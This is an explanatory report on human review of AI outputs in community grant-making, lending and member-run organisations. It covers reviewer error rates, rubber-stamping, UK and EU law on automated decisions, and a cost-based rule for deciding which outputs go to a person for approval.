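# Human-in-the-loop design for AI-assisted decisions in community governance and finance

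## What human approval of AI outputs involves

In a human-in-the-loop design, an AI output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. Lenders use this design for credit decisions, grant-makers for shortlisting, local authorities for public services, and member-run organisations for votes and spending. The output may be a score, a recommendation, a vote or an instruction to pay. The person may be a credit officer who has the full file, or a volunteer with forty applications to read before a meeting.

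### A grant application, from form to payment

Suppose a residents' association applies online for £4,000 to refit the kitchen of a community hall, attaching a budget and two builders' quotes. The funder uses software like that described in *The AI Scoring and Shortlisting Tool*, a help page from the grants platform ActionFunder. The software gives each application an overall score from 1 to 5 and a score on every criterion, with a written rationale.

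An approval gate is the point at which software holds an output until a person accepts, changes or rejects it. For example, software might score an association's grant application 2 on the grounds that the budget has no supporting evidence, when in fact it failed to read the attached quotes. If the funder shortlists only applications that score 3 or more, the 2 amounts to a recommendation to reject. At the approval gate, a grants officer opens the file, finds the quotes and shortlists the application.

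More people then take part. Runnymede Borough Council's *Community Grant Scheme*, which offers up to £5,000, illustrates the human stages. For its 2026 round, the council closed applications on 25 January, had a panel of officers and committee chairs review them first, and left the final decision to elected members at a meeting on 11 March. A finance officer pays the association only after a decision like that.

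If an AI gives a low score to a community hall's application for a kitchen, an officer who reads only the shortlist will never see it. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation that funds research, scores proposals with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and sends the lowest-scoring ones to two human experts for a quick review. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) explains that La Caixa rejects a proposal at this stage only if the model scores it low and both experts judge it weak. If either expert disagrees, three people give the proposal a full review. A weak proposal that gets a high score takes up some reviewing time but wastes no grant money, since it still goes to full review.

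### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) sets out a common three-way division of human involvement, taken from Methnani and colleagues. A human in the loop influences every decision cycle of the system. A human on the loop watches how the system behaves and intervenes only when necessary, as a supervisor of industrial robots does. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part during operation, usually because people lack the knowledge or react too slowly, with collision detection as the standard example.

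A practical way to tell the arrangements apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. If a loan officer leaves a recommended loan unopened and the borrower gets no money, the officer is in the loop. If the software will pay at five o'clock unless the officer stops it, the officer is on the loop, and the time before five is a veto window, a delay during which someone can stop an output before it takes effect. If the software declines a card payment in under a second, nobody has time to intervene.

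Most sizeable organisations mix these arrangements. A lender may let software approve small overdrafts alone but escalate doubtful business loans to a human reviewer before the output takes effect. A lender's assurance that it "keeps a human in the loop" is therefore of little use unless one knows which cases the human reviews.

Human reviewers can also do more than approve or reject an AI's output. Kaya and Bogers studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where since 2023 a recommender system has offered recruiters a list of candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can use the list or skip it, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves, and decide whom to contact. The lists with the least gender bias came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched on their own. Lists from the software alone and from recruiters who skipped the recommendations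 were more biased. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the vacancy looked, so differences between vacancies may explain some of the result.

### Approval beforehand and appeal afterwards

An approval gate can stop a wrong output before it affects anyone, whereas an appeal begins only after the decision has taken effect and somebody objects. Without the grants officer, the residents' association would have had to learn of its rejection, suspect a mistake and find the time to contest it, perhaps after the fund had spent its budget for the year. Appeals also catch almost no wrongly approved grants or loans, because hardly anyone contests a decision in their own favour.

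Appeals take far less staff time than reading every case, because staff hear only the contested ones. They also let the applicant bring evidence that no earlier reviewer saw. A funder with few staff might reasonably rely on appeals for small and reversible decisions. The argument is weaker for payments, since recovering money is harder than withholding it.

### How review fails

A reviewer can fail by approving a wrong output or by overturning a right one. An override is any reviewer decision that departs from the AI output, and a false override departs from an output that was right. The grants officer who rescued the hall's application made a good override. If the software had correctly scored the application 2 because the association was ineligible, the same decision would have been a false override. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects.

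Both errors count when judging whether review is worth having. Take 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers read them all and correct 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%. They also overturn 40 of the 950 recommendations that were right. The software alone would have produced 50 errors. Together with its reviewers it produces 60: the 20 they missed and the 40 they added. Review reduces the number of errors only if

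e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the share of right outputs that reviewers overturn. With 5% of outputs wrong and a catch rate of 60%, reviewers must overturn fewer than about 3.2% of the right ones. If the software improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, that ceiling falls to 0.6%. A reviewer who helped last year could thus do harm this year without having changed at all. The sum treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A lender may accept several needless refusals to avoid one fraudulent loan, and an applicant would weigh them differently.

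Measuring a catch rate also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. This is usually clear for eligibility rules but often unclear for judgements of quality. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers across 4,000 social science proposals. With agreement that low, an override on the merits may show only that a second person has different preferences. Catch rates are most informative for errors that can be confirmed later, such as a missing document, a false income figure or a duplicate payment.

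Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other available evidence. The grants officer would show it by opening the builders' quotes, seeing that they support the budget, and accepting the score of 2 anyway. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system because it is usually right; a complacent officer never opens the quotes. Kaya and Bogers cite an example from recruitment, in which Dell'Acqua found recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". The more experienced recruiters gained from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. (Why people behave like this is a separate question, with experiments of its own.)

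Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, for whatever reason. The clearest current example comes from AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little direction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations. A single programming task can set off dozens of these requests, turning users into what the paper calls "OK-button machines". The product count shows how common the requests are, but the paper's argument about how carefully people read them rests largely on an analogy with browser security warnings.

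The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts a significant decision about a person as automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. A decision that someone only rubber-stamps may therefore still count as automated.

### Who the reviewers are

In lending, the reviewer is usually a loan officer or underwriter, a paid employee with training in credit. Lenders commonly limit the size of loan each officer can approve, and larger loans go to a senior colleague or a committee. The officer can call the applicant, ask for financial accounts and gather soft information, which is hard to record as data, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit. An officer who stays in the job also learns which borrowers repaid.

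Grant programmes tend to divide the work between staff and a panel. Severn Trent's *How projects are assessed* describes how the water company does this. Staff check eligibility, carry out due diligence, score the applications and consult subject experts when necessary. A panel of customers then meets monthly or quarterly to decide on the applications that pass this internal review. The panel has the authority, but the staff have most of the training and see the applications first. If a funder organised like this gave the internal scoring to AI and let the scores decide what went forward, its panel could still reject a bad application that the AI had favoured, but could not approve a good one that the AI had screened out.

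Panels are also short of time. Gentoo's *What happens after you've applied?* explains that the housing association received so many applications that it moved to a three-month cycle to give its customer panel longer to read each one. Professional funders face similar pressure. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026), which draws on a national programme in India, describes early screening as done with limited time, incomplete information and high uncertainty. A scoring scheme can partly make up for a lack of training. Oxford City Council has community members and partner organisations score grants against fixed criteria, with 60% of the marks for local health and wellbeing outcomes and 10% each for criteria such as the applicant's skills and its understanding of the area.

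In local government, elected members can also be among the approvers. Runnymede's officers can advise, but its councillors decide, and they have that authority because they were elected, not because they were trained in assessment. Other councils rely more on specialists. In *Apply for funding for your voluntary and community organisations*, the Royal Borough of Greenwich says it will assess applications with experienced grant assessors, who may interview the applicant. An interview can help catch AI errors by bringing out facts that were missing from the form the software scored.

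In member-run organisations such as credit unions, housing co-operatives and residents' associations, the reviewers may be an elected board or the whole membership, and many of them are volunteers. The newest variety is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote on shared rules and funds through software on a blockchain, a record shared across many computers. Once a vote passes, the software can in many cases make the payment itself, without a treasurer's signature. DAO members generally need no training to vote and fit voting around other work. They often hold votes in proportion to the tokens they own, so a few large holders may in practice decide the outcome.

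### How much of finance runs without a reviewer

The usual baseline for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that 75% of firms used AI. Of the AI uses reported, 55% had some degree of automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. A draft impact assessment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), mistakenly gives the 2% as a share of automated decision-making uses only, which would be nearer 4%. The Bank's 55% also includes systems that pass critical or ambiguous decisions to a person, which the ICO's definition of automated decision-making may well exclude.

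The two regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms now use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed a longer questionnaire covering agents, 80% had them. All of that 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% of firms had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement. The matching 2024 figure was a share of uses rather than firms, so the match is a coincidence and not evidence that autonomy is unchanged.

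Adoption rates are similar worldwide. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) put AI adoption at 81% of surveyed financial firms, with 54% at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. About 55% named loss of human oversight as a leading risk.

Surveys give very different figures for AI autonomy. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The UK regulators' figure was 2%. The gap is probably due to definitions, since an agent that acts alone within fixed rules could count as autonomous in one survey and not in the other. Figures on checking also need care because organisations report on themselves. The ICO quotes a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they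 check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but these figures don't show whether the checks catch errors.

The FCA's *Mills Review*, published in July 2026, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. This shift has barely reached decisions about customers' money. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of UK firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting their plans for the coming year. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop.

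## Which decisions the law requires a person to take part in

Financial regulators may care more about accountability than about whether a person takes part in a decision. But lenders, councils and funders must also follow data protection law, under which human involvement affects what an organisation may do. Neither EU nor UK law generally requires a person to approve an AI output before it takes effect. In the EU, an organisation needs a specific legal ground to make a significant decision without human involvement. In the UK, since February 2026, it can usually do so as long as it tells those affected about the decision and lets them challenge it.

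### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

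An organisation may take such a decision without human involvement if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the individual has given explicit consent. If it relies on contract or consent, it must still let the individual obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A bank that lawfully uses software to refuse loans on either basis must therefore make a person available to the applicant after the refusal, but does not have to involve one before it.

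Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation could try to avoid it by having somebody click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds an organisation whether or not anyone complains. If it were only a right to object, a lender could automate its refusals until an applicant protested. The European Commission later tried to change the authorities' reading.

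Article 22 protects individuals, not organisations, so it probably wouldn't prevent a funder from using software alone to reject the residents' association that wanted £4,000 for its kitchen. It can apply to a hardship grant for a named tenant or a loan to a sole trader, because the applicants are individuals. Much community grant-making therefore has a human reviewer because the funder wants one or its own constitution requires one. The same is true of a DAO that pays other organisations.

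### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau whose scores banks and landlords use. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank or landlord "draws strongly" on it. In such cases, a bureau can no longer argue that it only supplied a number and that the bank took the decision.

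The ruling matters to any lender that relies on its loan officers to keep it outside Article 22. Suppose officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a cut-off. Although the officers have the power to lend, the score determines nearly every outcome, so calculating it probably counts as the decision. If the officers instead read the applicants' accounts and lend to 30 of the 100, the bank has a much better argument that they decide. The test has no fixed percentage, so lenders between these two cases have to judge for themselves whether Article 22 applies.

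In a later case, C-203/22, the court considered what an applicant can find out. Rijo explains that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, it must submit the claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. Loan officers could use the same information, since it is hard to disagree sensibly with a score without knowing what went into it.

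### The UK rules since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. EU rulings made after 2020 do not bind UK courts, so the courts may consider SCHUFA but need not follow it.

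The UK GDPR is the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under its Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from data about them.

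Article 22B still restricts the automation of significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. To automate such a decision, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. A hardship fund that scores applicants partly on disability would have to meet one of these conditions or involve a person in the decision.

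Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated and uses personal data, sensitive or not. The organisation must

- tell people about the decision,
- let them make representations,
- let them obtain human intervention, and
- let them contest the result.

Article 22D allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The central test could therefore change without a new Act.

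The ICO published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026). The final version does not appear to be out. The timetable on the ICO's *Technology* page lists it for winter 2026, and the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still described the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Organisations can use the draft to see how the regulator reads the law, but its details may still change.

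### A clerk who approves 200 scores an hour

The ICO's draft chapter on scope, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five expectations of a human reviewer. A clerk at a lender who confirmed 200 credit scores an hour, each leading to a loan or a refusal, would have 18 seconds for each score if they took no breaks.

| What the ICO expects of a reviewer | The clerk, with 18 seconds a score |
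|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome | The timing is right if the clerk acts before the refusal goes out. Whether 18 seconds amounts to a review is doubtful. |
| Is able to influence the outcome | Passes if the screen lets the clerk change the result. |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Passes on paper. Fails in practice if managers punish overrides or slow work. |
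| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Can pass, since this depends on training and not on speed. |
| Takes into account the data and factors behind the decision | Fails for any file that takes longer than 18 seconds to read. |

The clerk could therefore hold every formal power and still not count as meaningfully involved. A recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is close to this example. An employer's software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the manager has rubber-stamped those rejections, so they are solely automated decisions.

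The ICO sets no minimum review time. Eighteen seconds may be enough to check that two names match, but it is far too short to review a loan file with a year of bank statements.

Checking a sample of decisions is not enough either. The ICO expects the reviewer to meet the criteria in every decision, because the cases that nobody samples have no human involvement. A lender that sends the most doubtful 10% of applications to an officer still decides the other 90% automatically, and it owes those applicants the four safeguards. Funders that read only their shortlist are in a similar position when the applicants are individuals, because software rejected everyone who was not shortlisted.

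The lender can give the clerk more time for each file. At six minutes each, the same 200 files would take 20 hours. Alternatively, the lender can accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, which UK law now generally allows. Applicants may well be better off with the second option than with an 18-second review, because they learn that software made the decision and can ask for a person to review it properly.

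The ICO also wants a record of how the human took part. For this clerk, a log showing an approval every 18 seconds would be evidence against the lender. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an earlier proposal to monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because agreement alone proves little when the software is accurate. If 1% of scores are wrong, a clerk who catches every error would still have no overrides in about 13% of batches of 200.

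Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence it saw suggested the tools were making solely automated ones. This casts doubt on the figure in the ICO's impact assessment that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO attributes the low figure partly to systems that retain some human involvement. If much of that involvement is cursory, the true share is higher.

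### The Uber fine

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. The decision is dated 17 August 2026. Sterling reported it for Reuters on 21 August in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and the authority confirmed it the same day. It would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR.

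*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority's case summary published by the European Data Protection Board, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022 that came to light through complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22, and that it had also breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automation.

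*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains that the deactivations fell under Article 22 because of a "complete absence of human intervention", and that they were significant because a blocked driver cannot earn. Even a temporary suspension was enough. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. On this view, a chance to appeal after losing the income did not make up for the lack of human approval beforehand.

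Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The authority treated this as a case with no human reviewer, so even if the fine stands, it will remain unclear whether an organisation complies with the law when its reviewers approve everything without checking.

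### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems rather than single decisions, and its heaviest duties fall on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover two high-risk uses that matter to councils and lenders: evaluating whether an individual is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and evaluating an individual's creditworthiness or setting a credit score.

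According to the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages counts as high-risk whether the lender runs the model or a third party supplies it, but a system that only sets prices does not.

Fraud detection systems are exempt from the high-risk category, but only if detecting fraud is their main intended purpose, according to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*. A credit model that also flags suspicious applications would therefore stay high-risk. Tools against money laundering are normally outside the category too, unless the provider also intends them for judging creditworthiness. The GDPR has no matching exception, so a bank whose software freezes accounts could be exempt from the high-risk duties but still subject to Article 22. Some of Uber's unlawful suspensions came from fraud detection. The UK ICO's draft gives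 a frozen account as an example of a decision that can be significant.

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must reach its user in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies,
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act names as automation bias, and
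- interpret the output correctly.

The people assigned to oversight must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. These duties don't require them to approve every case. A bank might satisfy Article 14 with an on-the-loop arrangement, in which a supervisor monitors a credit model and can halt it. The bank would still have to determine separately whether Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to take part in each refusal. As *EU AI Act human oversight* points out, the Act sets a number of reviewers only for certain biometric identifications, not for credit decisions. Two people must separately verify those identifications before anyone acts on them.

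It is unusual for a law to name a psychological bias, and the provision has attracted criticism. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts the duty on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The 18-second clerk illustrates the problem. A software company can print a warning on the screen, but the bank sets the clerk's hourly target. The paper also expects the duty to be hard to enforce, and it is difficult to see how an inspector would prove that a clerk had not been "aware". (Whether awareness makes people check more carefully is a question for experiments.)

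These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay will last longer for many systems, because a model already on the market before December 2027 falls under the duties only once its design changes significantly. Suppliers may even keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no equivalent deadline. A bank that does not significantly change its scoring model could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely, though few lenders will want to keep an ageing model for that purpose.

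The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The ICO's draft is stricter on this point, as each reviewer should be suitably trained and qualified.

### Bank supervisors and accountability

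The remarks on accountability that Alexander reported in May 2026 do not bind banks in Britain, or in the United States, whose Federal Reserve is a member of the Financial Stability Board. But they fit how British supervision already works, where a named senior manager is accountable for an area of the business. If a credit model wrongly refuses thousands of people, that manager cannot shift the blame to a clerk who approved the model's decisions.

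This kind of accountability gives a bank a reason to test the whole system, including its reviewers, but it does not replace data protection law. A UK bank that removed its reviewers and relied on a responsible executive would still owe refused applicants the four safeguards.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. California's rules on automated decision-making technology are the closest equivalent among those Rijo surveys. The state's privacy regulator has finalised them, and they impose duties that apply from 1 January 2027.

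### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argues that human oversight rules can make flawed systems easier to adopt without fixing them, because officials can answer every concern by saying that a person will check. People often cannot do what these rules require, such as noticing when a score is wrong. When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to check tends to get the blame, rather than those who bought the software.

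Green would start earlier, with what he calls institutional oversight. Under his proposal, as summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution has to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. A council that wanted to score hardship applications would have to make the case to elected members before it ran any applications through the software. Johannes Walter, an economist at the ZEW research institute in Germany, shares some of Green's worry. He says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea".

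Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules assign responsibility. Without Article 22, the Uber drivers could have complained that the suspensions were unfair, but the Dutch authority would have had no ban on automated decisions to enforce. The rules also give regulators a review process to inspect. When employers said their managers reviewed every candidate, the ICO checked how they worked and found that low scorers were often rejected with little or no review. An organisation can go further and measure the share of errors its reviewers catch.

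The reply is stronger for a rule that requires evidence that human review works than for one that only requires a human reviewer. By that standard, the current law is only partly convincing. The ICO's draft calls for a record of how the human took part, and Article 14 calls for a system that people can oversee, but neither requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors. A lender could keep complete records, train its clerks and give them full authority to override the system, yet still not know whether they stop one wrong refusal in ten or nine in ten. Green's objection applies fully to that lender. A council deciding whether to buy a scoring system would do well to ask what share of errors reviewers catch before it relies on them for reassurance.

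## Choosing which outputs need approval

An organisation that knows roughly what share of errors its reviewers catch can set an approval threshold and send a case to a human reviewer when the estimated probability of error exceeds it. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much effort a review takes and how good the reviewer is. If the law requires a person to take part, the case goes to a reviewer however low the estimated probability of error.

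### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong output takes effect. If nobody reviews the output, the expected loss is pL.

If somebody does review it, the organisation pays c for the reviewer's time. (In the earlier sum c stood for the catch rate, which is h from here on.) The reviewer misses a share 1 − h of the wrong outputs, which leaves an expected loss of p(1 − h)L. The reviewer also overturns a share f of the right outputs, and each of these false overrides costs G. Because the output is right with probability 1 − p, false overrides add (1 − p)fG. Review therefore pays when

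pL > c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fG

Moving every term with p to the left gives the threshold:

p > (c + fG) / (hL + fG)

The numerator, c + fG, is the average cost of reviewing a correct output. The average gain from reviewing a wrong output is hL − c, and the denominator is the sum of that cost and gain. If reviews are free and both kinds of error cost the same, the formula reduces to the earlier rule for whether review cuts the number of errors.

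Take the residents' association and its £4,000 kitchen. Suppose the software recommends paying, and that a grant to the wrong project would waste half the money, so L is £2,000. A grants officer needs half an hour to check the file, which costs £15. The officer catches 60% of wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of right ones. Refusing a sound project costs £500, less than L because the money can go to another applicant. The threshold is

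(15 + 0.05 × 500) / (0.6 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 500) = 40 / 1,225 ≈ 3.3%

A review gains £82.50 on average if the recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, but loses £27.75 on average if the chance is 1%. More than half of the £40 in the numerator comes from false overrides rather than the officer's time. A funder that counted only staff time would set the threshold at 1.25% and review far too many applications.

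### Why a poor reviewer makes review worth less

If the officer catches only 14% of wrong recommendations and everything else is unchanged, the denominator falls to £305 and the threshold rises to about 13.1%. Reviewing the application with a 10% chance of error now loses £9.50 instead of gaining £82.50, because the officer's time and the false overrides cost as much as before but the review corrects far fewer errors.

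If reviewers miss most errors, then by the formula a manager should send them fewer cases, and only the more doubtful ones. Sending more could make matters worse, since catch rates can fall as the workload grows.

Raising the threshold leaves more errors unreviewed, so it is usually better to improve the review where possible. Suppose the officer catches 60% of errors when given a full hour, which costs £30. The threshold is then 4.5%, which is higher than the original 3.3% but much lower than the 13.1% for a cheap review that catches few errors.

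For very small sums, a review is not worth its cost, however likely an error is. If a wrong £100 grant wastes the whole £100 and an officer catches 14% of wrong grants, checking a grant that is certainly wrong saves £14 on average, but the check costs £15. A funder in that position would do better to improve its application form or check a few grants afterwards.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

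The idea of a threshold for handing cases over comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to classify an item. This literature calls declining "rejecting" the item, which is unrelated to refusing an applicant. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the classifier should decline whenever the expected loss from its own answer is at least the loss assigned to declining.

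A classifier that can decline to answer a yes-or-no question can use two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the version from Chow's 1970 paper. If the cost of declining is 0.2 times the cost of an error, the classifier answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. A lender could apply the same rule to the probability that a borrower will repay, and send applications in the middle band to a loan officer.

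Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to declining and ignores what happens afterward. If the grants officer were perfect (h = 1 and f = 0), the formula above would reduce to c / L, or 0.75% for the kitchen grant. The officer's mistakes account for the difference between 0.75% and 3.3%.

Learning to defer, a later line of machine learning research, accounts for those mistakes in the rule. Developers train the software on reviewers' past decisions as well as the right answers, so that it hands over the cases in which the reviewer is likely to do better. This matters because reviewers catch some types of error more often than others. Suppose two applications each have a 5% chance of a wrong recommendation. In one, the likely error is an unread builder's quote, which the officer would catch 90% of the time. In the other, it is forged accounts, which the officer would catch 10% of the time. Only the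 first application should go to the officer, because 5% is above the 2.2% threshold for the unread quote but below the 17.8% threshold for the forged accounts. The second may need a different check, such as asking the bank to confirm the balance.

Few community funders have the records to train such a system. They can still apply the principle manually by listing the errors their staff are good at finding and sending staff the applications most likely to contain those errors.

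### Reversible payments and irreversible refusals

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI in software security, gives five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action: how severe the harm could be, whether someone can undo the action, how little time there is to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. It treats reversibility as the most important because being able to undo an action "converts an error into a cost".

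Making a decision easier to reverse lowers L in the formula. If the funder pays £1,000 of the kitchen grant up front and the rest against invoices, it can stop after the first payment. If half of that payment is wasted, L drops from £2,000 to £500 and the threshold rises from 3.3% to 12.3%. The funder can then safely review fewer applications, even though the software hasn't improved.

But somebody has to notice an error before anyone can reverse it. Let D be the damage if the error stands, q the chance that someone finds and reverses it, and R the cost of doing so. Then

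L = (1 − q)D + qR

Suppose software pays a £4,000 grant twice. If the treasurer has a 90% chance of spotting the duplicate on the bank statement, and recovering the money costs £100 in staff time, the expected loss L is £490. Now suppose the software wrongly refuses a grant, which does £2,000 of damage to the association, and only 2% of such refusals lead to a successful appeal. If correcting the refusal also costs £100, L is about £1,960, four times as much. A wrong refusal may well last longer than a duplicate payment, even though the funder can reverse a refusal with one email and may have to chase a payment for months. This is because the only people with a reason to question the refusal don't know that software made a mistake.

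Reopening a refusal can take a public backlash, as a recent case shows. On 25 September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a network supported by the UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), had used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before anyone read them. Ten days later, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026), CRANE promised to redo the review for all applicants after a backlash from academics. The academics objected to the lack of human review, so their backlash doesn't show how many of the rejections were wrong. But CRANE's applicants had colleagues, a trade press and a public funder to embarrass, none of which a residents' association that lost £4,000 would have.

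At La Caixa, the Spanish research funder, two experts check each rejection the AI proposes before it takes effect. Science|Business reports that the AI screened out around one in six applications to one of the funder's biomedical calls. At that rate, a call with 600 applications would require about 200 quick readings to check 100 proposed rejections, a small workload for a funder that distributes €145 million a year.

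### Who decides what a mistake costs

The formula's result depends on L, and organisations tend to set L by their own losses. A funder that wrongly refuses the association still spends its budget on another project, so its own loss may be the £50 cost of handling awkward correspondence. If L is £50 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold for reviewing a refusal is about 73%, so the funder would review almost none. If L is £2,000, the damage to the association, the threshold is 3.3% again.

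A lender has a similar incentive. It may lose the whole loan if it wrongly approves an applicant, but a wrong refusal costs it only the profit on one customer, even though the applicant may lose a house.

When a fund is oversubscribed, there is a fair argument for not counting the applicant's whole loss, because every refusal pays for another project and the community loses only the difference in value between the two. This argument holds for close calls on merit. It is much weaker if the software refused an eligible applicant because it failed to read an attachment, since the applicant followed the rules and the funder didn't. It doesn't help a lender, because the money withheld from one borrower doesn't necessarily go to another who needed it more.

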